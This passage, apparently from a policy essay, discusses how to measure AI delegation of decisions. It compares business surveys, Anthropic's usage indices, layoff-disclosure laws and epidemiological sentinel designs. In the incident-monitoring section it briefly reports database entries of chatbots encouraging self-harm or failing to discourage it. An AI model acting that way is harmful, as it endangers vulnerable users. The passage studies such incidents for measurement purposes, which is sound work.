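A second rewording followed in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", explains that this was formerly called AI, and gives new examples such as pricing and computer vision for quality control. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* gives the answers before and after:

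| Answer | Last survey with "AI" | First survey with "SI" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24.6% | 24.2% |
| No | 65.8% | 61.9% |
| Do not know | 9.6% | 13.9% |

Reported use fell slightly, but excluding respondents who did not know, it rose from 27.2 to 28.1 percent. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase in "don't know" answers, and the next survey put use at 25.0 percent. A delegation panel would also have to decide whether to exclude managers who cannot tell whether anyone reviews a decision, so it would have to publish their number along with the rate.

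### What the sector figures show

Tracking a panel of sectors requires reliable figures for each one. In the BTOS survey that closed on 3 May 2026, 39.7 percent of businesses in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, used AI. The rate was 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, about 14 percent in retail and 19.8 percent across all businesses, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. The Bureau found no statistically significant change in information or finance since December.

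Sector rates may still have changed. Goldschlag puts the standard error of a sector's rate, a measure of its random sampling error, at 1 to 3 percentage points. With a standard error of 2 points, two readings have to differ by about 5.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The national rate rose by about 2 points over those months, and a sector's rate could have risen by that much, or twice as much, without the survey detecting it. Averaging several surveys reduces the noise, but the average responds more slowly to a real rise.

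Information and finance have high rates in both BTOS and the Ramp index, but other sectors rank differently. In the May BTOS survey, health care and social assistance was at 21.9 percent, slightly above the national rate and well above retail's 14 percent. In the Ramp index, health care ranks below both retail and manufacturing. One possible explanation is that clinics get AI inside their medical-records software, which Ramp does not count as a payment to an AI company. Another is that the hospitals and shops that use Ramp's cards differ from those that don't. The choice of early sectors would therefore depend on which source was used.

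The BTOS sector rates also omit many of the firms most relevant to a delegation panel. If a business operates in more than one sector, the Bureau counts it in the national total but in none of the sector rates. A retailer that also runs warehouses would probably be missing from the retail figure. Large firms are more likely to have several lines of business, and they use AI the most.

BTOS excludes public administration, farms, railways and religious organisations. It therefore does not record whether government offices use AI to decide who receives a benefit or which tax returns to audit. Those decisions matter a good deal to the concern that states could come to depend less on their citizens.

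### Questions closer to delegation

The AI supplement covered somewhat more than adoption. From November 2025 to February 2026, the Bureau asked businesses which of 15 functions they used AI in, and whether AI had helped workers with tasks, replaced tasks or created new ones. It had also run a supplement two years earlier.

The results suggest that AI seldom replaces workers' tasks outright. In the second supplement, 66 percent of firms reported that AI only helped workers with their tasks. Of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71 percent had replaced a small number of tasks. In an earlier paper on the first supplement, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found that about 27 percent of firms using AI had replaced some worker tasks.

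The two supplements cannot show whether replacement is rising. Subtracting 66 from 100 leaves 34 percent, but this is not comparable with the earlier 27 percent because it includes firms where AI created new tasks without replacing any. The base may also differ. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* describes the 66 percent as a share of AI users, while TechInformed describes it as a share of the firms that reported any effect on worker tasks, which is a smaller group.

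Replacing a task is also different from delegating a decision. Software that drafts refusal letters an employee used to draft has replaced a task, but a loan officer may still decide whether to refuse the loan. A bank that adds automated credit-limit reviews, as in the earlier example, delegates decisions without replacing anyone's task.

Employment figures have the same weakness, because staff numbers could stay the same while the staff stopped making decisions. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 95.7 percent of businesses in the second supplement saw no effect of AI on their total employment over six months, with the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. This is useful evidence about jobs, as is Stanford's Canaries Dashboard, which tracks employment in occupations exposed to AI.

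Deloitte, a consulting firm, asked much more directly about delegation in a survey of 3,500 business leaders in 25 countries. IO+'s *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (2026) reports that 40 percent of their organisations let AI make decisions or act without human approval to some or a moderate extent. In 23 percent of the organisations, it was unclear who was responsible when an AI system caused harm.

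The 40 percent is a share of organisations, so it is not a delegation rate. A company that lets software approve refunds under ten dollars could give the same answer as one that lets it settle a third of its insurance claims. The leaders also had to judge for themselves what counted as human approval. A leader whose staff click "confirm" without reading might sincerely answer that people approve everything.

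A survey of workers by the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation and the polling company Ipsos gives a much lower number. It found that half of workers at small businesses use AI. MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that only 6 percent of those users, or about 3 percent of all small-business workers, automate workflows with minimal human involvement. The survey seems to have recorded each person's main use, so it would miss someone who mostly drafts e-mails but has also automated the invoices. It would also miss software that the owner set up and no employee operates. The two figures are compatible because the 40 percent counts organisations of any size, while the 3 percent counts individual workers in small businesses.

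The Census Bureau may be able to collect better data through BTOS. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Bureau invited comments on revising the survey to cover AI's economic effects. The Bureau could, for example, ask businesses how many refund requests they received in the last two weeks and how many of those requests were settled by software before an employee looked at them. The two answers would allow a rough estimate of the share settled that way. It would be rough because respondents wouldn't have time to examine decision logs. The Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) estimates that the average respondent spends nine minutes on the whole questionnaire.

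### What Anthropic's records add

AI companies can see what people ask their systems to do, so their usage data does not rely on people's memory. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes three sets of figures relevant to delegation.

The Anthropic Economic Index sorts uses of Claude into automation and augmentation. In automation, the user gives Claude a task to complete with little further discussion, while in augmentation the two work on it together, for instance by revising a draft several times. Anthropic also separates chats from requests made through its API, which lets customers' own software send work to Claude.

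API use reveals more about delegation than chat does, because a person has to type each chat message, while a program can send thousands of requests unattended. But in both cases Anthropic sees only the exchange with Claude. Suppose an insurer uses software to ask Claude whether to pay a claim. The request could look the same whether the answer goes straight to the customer or waits in a queue for an employee. A chat in which someone has Claude write an entire contract would count as automation even if a lawyer then spent a day checking it.

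Sorting conversations by type of work is difficult too. Bick and colleagues find that measures built on chat logs tend to put too many conversations into activities common to many occupations. A request to "shorten this letter" might come from a bank or a school, a distinction a sector panel would need.

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026, looks at what Claude does when it can operate other software. About half of the tool calls (individual actions such as running a program or changing a file) made through the API were in software engineering. The study also found that experienced users of Anthropic's programming agent approve fewer individual steps.

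An engineer who approves single steps automatically may still review the finished change, so automatic approval does not make the merge a delegated decision. A rise in automatic approval with experience does not prove a rise over time, because people who disliked the agent may have stopped using it, leaving the more trusting ones among the experienced users. Since software accounts for half of the actions, a trend in the total would mostly reflect programmers' habits.

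Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closest to a delegation rate because, unlike the surveys, it estimates how much of a stated body of work an AI system directs. That work is the company's own AI research and development. The estimated share that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, so quickly that a yearly survey could have missed the entire increase.

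The work that Claude leads remains under human supervision, but the index does not show whether supervisors examine each decision before it takes effect. Anthropic is measuring its own product in its own offices, with ratings made by its own models, and it has a commercial interest in how capable that product appears. It is also among the firms most likely to hand work to AI early, so its 26 percent does not indicate the level at a hospital or a building firm. If outside auditors applied the same method to a few hundred ordinary firms and checked who had reviewed which decisions, the result would be close to a sentinel panel.

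The table sets out what each source could contribute to one.

| Source | What it records | What it lacks for measuring delegation |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Share of US businesses using AI, every two weeks, by sector and size | Any count of decisions; government; a fixed set of firms |
| BTOS AI supplement | Business functions using AI, and effects on tasks and jobs; run twice | Whether anyone reviews the AI's decisions |
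| Real-Time Population Survey | Share of US workers using generative AI, and how often, every quarter | Software that runs without a worker |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives' reports of seven AI technologies, November 2025 | Regular AI readings; any measure of human review |
| Eurostat's enterprise survey | AI technologies used by EU firms with ten or more employees, every year | Frequent readings; very small firms; decisions |
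| Ramp AI Index | Share of Ramp's customers paying for AI | Free and built-in AI; a random sample; what the AI does |
| Deloitte's survey | Share of organisations that let AI act without approval | The share of decisions involved; any check on the answers |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Automation and augmentation in uses of Claude | Other companies' AI; what people do with the output |
| Anthropic's agent study | Agents' actions by field, and automatic approval | Review of the finished work; much evidence outside software |
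| R&D Automation Index | Share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads | Independent ratings; other firms; proof that decisions went unreviewed |

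## Choosing between a sentinel panel and universal reporting

None of these sources counts delegated decisions, so somebody would have to collect new data. A government could make every firm report a few facts about its AI systems, or investigators could examine a small number of firms thoroughly. Public health uses both designs, sometimes for the same disease.

Countries use both designs for influenza. They follow ordinary seasonal flu through sentinel doctors and hospitals, but use universal reporting for human infections with a new subtype of influenza A, which means every site must report every case. They do this because a single case of a new subtype could be the start of a pandemic, while one more case of seasonal flu makes little difference to anyone's plans. International rules from 2005 require countries to be able to report a new-subtype infection to WHO within 48 hours of confirming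 it (Ortiz, Sotomayor and colleagues, 2009, *Strategy to Enhance Influenza Surveillance Worldwide*).

### What each system costs

Universal reporting is meant to cover everyone, but many cases never reach the register. The patient has to see a doctor, the doctor has to order a test, the test has to detect the disease, and somebody has to send in the report. If each step happens 80 percent of the time, the register receives only 41 percent of cases. Even Merk and colleagues' volunteers in Stockholm, who only had to report their own illnesses, left out more than half of them.

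Epidemiologists call the share of real cases that reach a register its completeness. They can estimate it by comparing the register with a second list. Suppose doctors report 300 cases of a disease to the register, and hospital records list 200 patients with it, 80 of whom are also on the register. Completeness is then about 40 percent (80 of 200), and the true number of cases is about 750 (300 divided by 0.4). This works only if being on one list doesn't make a patient more likely to be on the other. Hospital patients are often sicker and easier to diagnose, so the method can overstate completeness and understate the total.

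Universal reporting also produces thin data, because a requirement that applies to every firm has to be quick to fulfil. About 117,000 businesses answered the Census Bureau's AI supplement last winter. The Bureau estimates that its questionnaire takes nine minutes, so they spent about 17,500 hours on it in total. The same time divided among a panel of 300 firms would allow 58 hours for each, enough to read decision logs and test the reviewers with planted errors.

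A sentinel network concentrates its effort on a few sites. Ortiz and colleagues recommend choosing a few well-run hospitals and collecting data on nearly all the severe patients there, rather than on a handful of patients from each of many hospitals. They warn that expanding a network quickly can make its data worse. With few sites, auditors can also check patient records to confirm that each hospital counted the right cases.

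The usual weakness of a sentinel panel is the denominator. A hospital knows how many flu patients it admitted but often not how many people would have gone there if they had fallen ill, so it can't calculate a rate. Ortiz and colleagues suggest choosing hospitals in places where the size of the population is known. A delegation panel would have less trouble with this, because a bank's records should show how many loan applications it decided, with or without AI. The panel would still need the number of loan decisions nationwide to estimate a national total.

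Where the two systems disagreed in Argentina, Chile and Mexico during the COVID-19 pandemic, the comparison can't show which was wrong, because a national case count depends on who gets tested. In the year of the swine flu pandemic, Ortiz and colleagues wrote that counting cases nationally in the middle of an outbreak may be neither necessary nor feasible, and that a few sentinel sites could supply most of the critical information. But death figures from Argentina's three sentinel hospitals matched the national figures poorly, which suggests some caution about relying on so few sites.

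### The chance of catching a rare case

Suppose the sentinel sites cover a share c of the population, and k cases occur independently of each other. Each case has a probability of 1 − c of occurring outside the sites. The probability that all k do so is (1 − c)ᵏ, so the chance that the sites receive at least one case is

P = 1 − (1 − c)ᵏ.

If coverage c is 2 percent, about that of Spain's flu network, the sites have an 18 percent chance of receiving at least one of ten cases and a 95 percent chance of receiving at least one of 150. As a rule of thumb, a 95 percent chance takes about 3/c cases. This is why Ortiz and colleagues think a sentinel network is unlikely to detect a new flu subtype, except by luck or after the virus has begun to spread steadily.

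Clustering lowers the chance further. If the 150 cases occur in 15 outbreaks of ten, and each outbreak falls entirely inside or entirely outside the sentinel sites, there are only 15 independent chances and P drops to 26 percent. If all 150 are in one town, P is 2 percent. The sites receive an average of three cases in every version, but with clustering they usually receive none and occasionally receive many. Delegation would probably cluster too, because one software supplier can switch off human review for all its customers in a single update, and those customers may all be in one industry.

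The sites also have to recognise the cases they receive. If they recognise half, c effectively falls from 2 to 1 percent, and the chance of noticing at least one of 150 independent cases falls from 95 to 78 percent.

A panel of firms would cover far less than 2 percent of the economy unless it included very large ones. For a panel of 300 firms drawn at random from the 1.2 million businesses in the Census Bureau's survey sample, c would be 0.025 percent. If 150 firms had done something unusual, the panel would have a 4 percent chance of including at least one of them. About 12,000 firms would have to have done it for that chance to reach 95 percent.

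The formula works for a register too, with completeness in place of c. At 40 percent completeness, a single case has a 40 percent chance of being on the register, and ten cases have a 99 percent chance of producing at least one report. A register that misses most cases is still much better than a small panel at finding rare ones. But this assumes that reporters omit cases independently. If every company's lawyers give the same advice about what to disclose, a thousand cases might be no more likely than one to produce a report.

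### New York's checkbox

New York has tried universal reporting on a question close to delegation. In March 2025 its Department of Labor began requiring employers that announce large layoffs to mark on the notice form whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses and, if so, to name the technology. According to the National Law Review (2026), more than 160 companies filed notices in about a year, and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Layoffs Test New York's Ability to Track Job Losses* (2026) reports that a department spokesperson confirmed this, and that the companies included Amazon and Goldman Sachs, which both use AI in their operations.

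The detection formula helps interpret a count of zero. If each company had a 2 percent chance of both having cut jobs partly because of automation and being willing to report it, there would be only about a 4 percent chance that all 160 companies left the box empty. So either very few of these layoffs involved automation, or very few employers were willing to report it.

Other counts make the second explanation more likely. The employment firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 American job cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of all cuts, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Another tracker, SkillSyncer, had recorded 267 layoff events by July 2026, and companies explicitly cited AI or automation in 56 percent of them, according to the National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the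 Nation's First System* (2026). These figures cover different places and periods, and one counts jobs while the other counts events, so they can't be used to calculate how complete New York's reports are. They also rest on what companies chose to announce, and a company may like to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. But if AI contributed to about a fifth of layoffs in New York, a count of zero would be very hard to explain by chance.

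Part of the problem may be that the question asks for a cause. An employer who buys AI software and loses a big customer in the same quarter can honestly give the lost customer as the reason for a layoff. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, wants clear guidance on what counts and says that without it "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". A question about delegation could avoid this difficulty by asking for a fact the firm can look up, such as whether an employee opened the file before the refusal went out.

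The form also misses small layoffs. A mass layoff generally has to affect at least 25 full-time employees to require a notice (Gutstein and Uddin, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs*, 2025). A nurses' union says that a Bronx hospital replaced 12 nurses with AI (TechSpot, *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*, 2026), and those layoffs alone would be too few. Layoff notices under the federal law also leave out remote workers, smaller employers' staff and independent contractors (Beech, *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, 2026).

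### Newer reporting duties

California's version requires more detail. If AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the employer will have to state how many jobs are affected, which functions it will automate and what type of technology it will use. The state will publish a summary every quarter. The National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026) gives January 2027 as the effective date, while Giella gives July. Connecticut also began linking layoff notices to AI in October 2026. In all three states, these rules don't require a firm to report anything if it delegates decisions to AI without large layoffs.

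A federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), would extend the idea to the whole country. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in November 2025. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs, and the Department of Labor to publish quarterly figures on layoffs, hiring and retraining, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senators Introduce Bill Requiring Transparency on AI Job Losses* (2025). House members introduced their own version in the summer of 2026. By late October the Senate bill had stalled despite bipartisan support, according to a New York Times report relayed in *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險*, an article in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal.

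New York's AI Labor Information Act, which the state legislature passed in June 2026, comes closest to universal reporting of delegation. Every publicly traded company operating in the state, and every other business there with more than 50 employees, would report each year on the tasks its AI systems perform, how often it uses them and what human oversight they have. Mondaq's *AI In The Empire State, Two Bills Could Create New Compliance Obligations* (2026) adds that the state would publish totals by sector, region and business size, and could fine a company up to $500 for each day it failed to report. In August, the bill's sponsors were still calling on Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

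Even if the act becomes law, it would be slow to give early warning. Companies would report by 1 March on the previous calendar year, so the state could learn about a change made in January as much as 14 months later. The whole recorded rise in Anthropic's R&D Automation Index took about half that time. A firm's description of its oversight also wouldn't show whether managers read what they approve. The Department of Labor would design the forms, so it could ask how many decisions there were and how many an employee examined first, but it couldn't check the answers without audits.

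Governments may be reluctant to report on themselves too. New York's LOADinG Act, which covers automated decisions in state government, originally combined transparency rules with job protections for public employees. According to Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act*, legislators repealed the transparency rules before they took effect, while the job protections grew to cover nearly every public employer in the state. The institute, a think tank, opposes the job protections because they slow the use of AI. These protections may keep delegation low by stopping agencies from giving staff duties to software, but without the transparency rules, outsiders are less likely to find out whether they do.

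### Treating AI incidents like disease reports

Several governments have passed laws requiring reports of harm from AI. Tracking harm differs from tracking delegation but raises similar problems. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) describes the reporting duties in these laws as narrow and fragmented. The EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported to the authorities, but it doesn't require anyone to combine or publish the reports. California's law and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, cover only a handful of developers of the most advanced AI and only very serious events. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction with AI-specific incident reporting.

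Researchers therefore rely on databases of news stories. More stories could mean that AI systems have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested in them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses three corrections from epidemiology to separate these explanations.

The first step corrects for the delay between an incident and its appearance in the database, which averaged 170 days for self-driving vehicles. Counts for recent months are always too low because many reports are still to come. If past experience shows that 40 percent of incidents appear within three months, and eight have appeared for a month that ended three months ago, the corrected count is 20. The second step divides this count by exposure, the amount of use that could have led to harm, which for vehicles is the number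 of miles driven autonomously in California. The third step uses a measure of public attention, such as Google searches, to estimate how much of a rise comes from publicity. The aim is to place each kind of harm in one of six phases, from no known cases, through rapid expansion, to rare and under control.

Self-driving vehicles are a useful test because California requires companies to report every collision during testing on public roads, which gives a fuller count to compare with the news. Abraham and colleagues had 75 incidents from the news database over 128 months, and more than half of those months had none. They concluded that statistical models alone were inadequate for judging risk, and that a panel of experts should make the final decision with the models' help. This seems right for such sparse data, but it makes the result depend on who is on the panel.

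The corrections can be no more accurate than the data used to make them. Nobody records how many deepfakes (faked images, audio or video of real people) are produced, so Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs on the site GitHub. This number may reflect programmers' interest better than fraudsters' use.

A single entry can also dominate a count. Mengesha and colleagues searched a database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Most of the twelve described individual cases or safety tests, so nearly all of the increase must come from the three that described larger groups of users.

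Mengesha and colleagues deal with such uncertainty by looking at trends in exposure and in harm per unit of exposure. They don't estimate a quantity when the evidence is so weak that experts' plausible range for it spans more than a factor of 100. A delegation panel could likewise publish no rate for a sector where auditors can't tell who reviewed what.

They also observe that researchers rarely know how many decisions are automated, a number that a delegation panel would supply. Suppose reports of wrongful loan refusals by AI double in a year. The rate of reported harm per refusal made without human review has halved if the number of such refusals has quadrupled, but doubled if that number hasn't changed. Incident reports alone can't show which has happened, and a panel that counted only delegation wouldn't show whether any harm had occurred.

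### Which delegation to sample and which to report

The choice depends mainly on how many cases could occur before someone would need to respond. If the answer is well above 3/c, and the cases are spread across many firms and suppliers, a panel will probably include some of them in time. If it is much lower, only universal reporting has a reasonable chance. These invented examples apply the rule:

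| Form of delegation | Cases before a response is needed | Suitable system |
|---|---|---|
| Shops let software approve small refunds | Very many | Panel |
| Banks let software refuse small loans | Very many | Panel |
| A benefits office lets AI stop payments without review | One office, since it decides for thousands of people | Universal reporting by offices, with audits of their decisions |
| A grid operator lets AI cut off a city's power without approval | One | Universal reporting |
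| A company lets an AI system create and fund further agents without approval | One | Universal reporting |

For the last three, it would make sense to report the arrangement instead of each decision. A benefits office would file one report when it first allowed software to stop payments on its own, and another if it gave the software more authority. This would keep the work small even for an office that makes a million decisions a year. Given what happened with New York's checkbox, the list of reportable arrangements would have to be short and factual.

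A hybrid would combine the register with the panel. In public health, Ortiz and colleagues suggest that countries with a national reporting system choose a few sites within it for intensive training and close follow-up. For AI, auditors could also visit a sample of firms to check how complete the register is. Suppose they visit 100 of a country's 1,000 large banks and utilities and find 40 reportable arrangements, only 10 of which are on the register. The register is then about 25 percent complete for these industries. If it lists 100 of their arrangements, the real number is about 400, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 250 to 700 because the sample is so small. Firms that expect a visit may report more than others, so the auditors should choose firms at random and give no notice.

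Some forms of delegation would move from the register to the panel as they became common. The first hospital to let AI discharge patients without a doctor's review would be worth reporting individually. Once hundreds of hospitals did it, another report would add little, and investigators would learn more by studying a few hospitals closely to measure what share of discharges no doctor had reviewed.

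## Checking that the sentinels and the economy share an exposure

A panel of a few hundred firms can reveal something about the whole economy only if the causes that lead those firms to delegate decisions also affect other firms. This condition is called shared exposure, and coal mines are the clearest example of it.

The physiologist John Scott Haldane proposed in 1895 that mines use a warm-blooded animal to detect carbon monoxide, and some had canaries by 1896, according to the encyclopedia article *Canary in a coal mine*. Carbon monoxide has no colour or smell, so it can overcome people before they notice it. The canary breathed the same air as the miners, and the gas poisoned both in the same way, by taking the place of oxygen in the blood. Because a canary breathes much faster for its size, it absorbed a dangerous dose sooner. The miners could see by lamplight when it swayed or fell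 off its perch, and they usually still had time to leave. The bird was no help with other dangers, such as a roof collapse, which would have hit it and the miners at the same moment.

### Crows and chickens

People and birds both catch West Nile virus from mosquitoes. When the virus reached New York in 1999, people fell ill and birds died over the same months. Laboratories confirmed the infection in 295 dead birds, 262 of them American crows. *Crow deaths as a sentinel surveillance system for West Nile virus* (Eidson, Komar and colleagues, 2001) describes these deaths as critical in identifying what was making people ill. In 2000 the state had a system for reporting dead birds, and *Dead bird surveillance as an early warning system for West Nile virus* (Eidson, Kramer and colleagues, 2001) reports that infected birds were found more than three months before the first human cases.

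Crows have some of the canary's advantages. West Nile virus usually kills them, and they are large, widespread and easy to recognise, as Eidson, Schmit and colleagues (2005) note in *Dead Crow Density and West Nile Virus Monitoring, New York*.

Dead birds were better at revealing West Nile virus than at showing how many people would fall ill. In 2000 they provided the first confirmation of the virus in 60 of New York's 62 counties, but Staten Island had ten human cases while upstate counties had none. The density of dead crows was a better guide to human cases. It was high on Staten Island, moderate in the surrounding counties, which had very few human cases, and low upstate (Eidson, Miller and colleagues, 2001, *Dead crow densities and human cases of West Nile virus*). In Chicago in 2002, people in areas with many early crow deaths were three times as likely to fall ill as people elsewhere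 (Watson, Jones and colleagues, 2004, *Dead Crow Reports and Location of Human West Nile Virus Cases*). Watson, Jones and colleagues made this comparison after the epidemic, so it did not test a forecast.

A dead crow may have died of something other than West Nile virus. *A GIS-driven integrated real-time surveillance pilot system for national West Nile virus* cites an Illinois study in which 90.5 percent of dead crows tested positive and a New York study in which 47 percent did. Someone also has to find the crow and report it, so the system probably misses infections where few people or few crows live.

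Sentinel chickens avoid some of these problems. Mosquito-control programmes keep flocks where they expect infected mosquitoes and regularly test the birds' blood, as dvm360's *Chickens an unlikely ally in disease detection* describes. The programmes know how many chickens they have and where the birds live, so they can calculate an infection rate.

But a flock is exposed only to the mosquitoes near its coop, and a small flock gives an imprecise estimate. In a dry region of Senegal, *Use of Sentinel Chickens to Study the Transmission Dynamics* (2008) estimated that 14 percent of the chickens caught the virus in the 2003 rainy season, with a 95 percent interval from 7 to 29 percent. If infections were independent, then at a 14 percent rate a flock of ten would have a 78 percent chance of including at least one infected bird. At 7 percent, the chance would be 52 percent.

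### A framework for judging sentinels

*A framework for evaluating animals as sentinels for infectious disease surveillance* (Halliday, Meredith and colleagues, 2007) sets out how to decide whether an animal is a suitable sentinel. A later paper, *Domestic Dogs Exposed to Orthopoxvirus in Urban Areas of Brazil*, summarises the framework's three requirements. The sentinel must respond detectably to the disease, for example by producing antibodies. It must have some connection with the target population, such as living in the same place. And the disease must have a route to both.

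The Brazilian dogs met the first two requirements. They had antibodies to orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and they lived close to people. But the researchers did not know how the dogs had caught the virus or how often the dogs went outside. If dogs catch it from rodents while roaming and people catch it some other way, infected dogs are a poor guide to human risk.

A sentinel does not have to match the target population exactly. *Dogs (Canis familiaris) as Sentinels for Human Infectious Disease* notes that greater exposure or susceptibility could allow earlier detection, as the canary's fast breathing did. A different route of exposure is a bigger problem, because the sentinel may then respond to something that never reaches the target population.

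Researchers who use animals as sentinels often don't check whether people share the animals' exposure. *Animals as Sentinels of Human Environmental Health Hazards* (Rabinowitz, Gordon and colleagues, 2005) examined a random sample of 100 animal sentinel studies, half on infections and half on chemical or physical hazards. Only 38 had evidence that people shared the animals' exposure, 31 included any data on human health, and 11 considered whether animals and people differed in susceptibility. Evidence of shared exposure appeared in 68 percent of the infection studies but only 8 percent of the others. The search for chemical studies had excluded research on humans, which may explain part of the difference.

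They also criticise the common method of comparing animals at a polluted site with animals of the same species far away. The two groups may differ genetically or in other ways, so something other than the pollution may have made one of them sick. Comparing software companies with hospitals to find out what AI does would have the same weakness.

### How delegation reaches a sector

For AI, the sentinel's response would be a rise in its delegation rate, and it could be connected to other sectors by buying software from the same suppliers. The route is harder to establish because there are at least five. Software engineering is a useful test case because it accounts for about half of the agent actions that Anthropic recorded. The sorting in this table is based on judgement rather than measurement.

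| Route | In software engineering | In other sectors | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common models and vendors | Programming agents run on a few general-purpose models | Banks and clinics use many of the same models, often inside specialised software | Mostly |
| Falling prices | A price cut makes long agent tasks affordable | The same cut reaches every buyer but matters less where computing is a small part of the cost | Mostly |
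| Competition | Rivals release new versions quickly, and many customers can switch | Strong in retail and logistics, weak for courts and public hospitals | Partly |
| Cheap checking of outputs | Automated tests find many faults within minutes | A bad loan may take years to default, and a wrong diagnosis may never come to light | Mostly specific to software |
| Liability and licensing | Most programmers need no licence | Doctors and lawyers do, and can lose it | Specific to each sector |

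The distinction matters because different causes can produce the same reading. Suppose a firm delegates a class of decisions once the saving from leaving a person out (s) exceeds a barrier (b), which is the cost of checking the output some other way plus the expected cost of mistakes and penalties. In this invented example, s is $2 per decision, and b is $3 for code changes and $6 for small loans. If cheaper models raise s to $4 everywhere, software firms start to delegate, and the gap for lenders halves from $4 to $2. If better automated tests instead lower b for code to $1, software firms start to delegate and the panel records the same rise, but lenders are no closer to delegating than before.

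Investigators could distinguish the two by comparing delegation across different kinds of code. Some code has thorough automated tests and some has almost none, and some, such as code for medical devices, has to satisfy regulators. If delegation rises only where tests are good and rules are light, software's own advantages are probably responsible. If it also rises for regulated code and poorly tested code, perhaps from a lower starting point, better or cheaper models are a more likely cause, and there is more reason to expect the same rise in other sectors.

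Until someone makes that comparison, software seems a plausible sentinel for work such as bookkeeping, where many errors show up when the accounts fail to balance. It is a doubtful sentinel for surgery or deciding prison sentences.

### Testing for a shared exposure

A new model becomes available to many sectors on the same day, so investigators could check whether delegation rates in those sectors rise together afterwards. They would have to compare the weeks after a release with ordinary weeks, because two rates that both climb for years will be closely correlated even if they have nothing to do with each other.

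The test is better at showing that sectors share an exposure than at ruling it out, because a hospital may spend a year approving software that a start-up installs in an afternoon, and several newer models will have come out by then. Outages would be a useful addition to the test. If a popular model goes offline for three hours and unreviewed decisions fall in both lending and logistics, the two sectors evidently depend on the same supplier, though they may have had different reasons for delegating.

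Investigators could also check whether firms with more exposure go on to delegate more. They might score each firm's exposure as the share of its decisions that rest entirely on documents a model can read. The score has to come before the outcome and must not depend on it, or the test is circular. Comparing firms within one sector would reduce the problem that Rabinowitz and colleagues found in comparisons between distant sites.

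A further check uses a placebo, meaning a sector or class of decisions that the supposed cause should not affect. One candidate is decisions that the law requires a person to examine. If their measured delegation rate rises as fast as the rate for other decisions, either firms are breaking the law or the measurement is wrong, perhaps because auditors have become stricter about what counts as review.

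### The Canaries Dashboard

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab already uses the idea of a canary to track AI's effect on jobs. It publishes its Canaries Dashboard every month with the research arm of ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing over 26 million American workers. At launch, the dashboard covered 25,000 firms, which had 4.6 million tracked workers in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. To follow the same firms over time, it includes only those with five years of ADP records, so it misses firms that open or close.

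The Lab says that the sample represents neither the entire American labour market nor all of ADP's clients. It ranks occupations by AI exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to automation by language models. In the sample, 38 percent of workers are in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 6 percent are in the least exposed fifth. The Lab plans to reweight the sample in future versions.

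The best-known result, from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), concerns workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). With data to July 2025, the gap was 15 percent. The gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, so the study found no sign of widespread job losses.

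The study includes versions of two of the tests. More exposure brought a larger response, though not in even steps. Compared with the least exposed fifth of occupations, employment of young workers was 4 percentage points higher in the second fifth, 1 lower in the third, 15 lower in the fourth and 18 lower in the most exposed. The sudden drop between the third and fourth fifths could mean that AI has little effect below some level of exposure, or that something else has hurt office work, which is more common among the exposed occupations.

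Experienced workers served as the placebo group because they do the same kinds of jobs in the same economy. Among workers over 50, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations was only about 1 point, which makes a general decline in the most exposed occupations a less likely explanation. The comparison doesn't rule out a cause that mainly affects young people, such as a slowdown in hiring, because experienced workers already have jobs.

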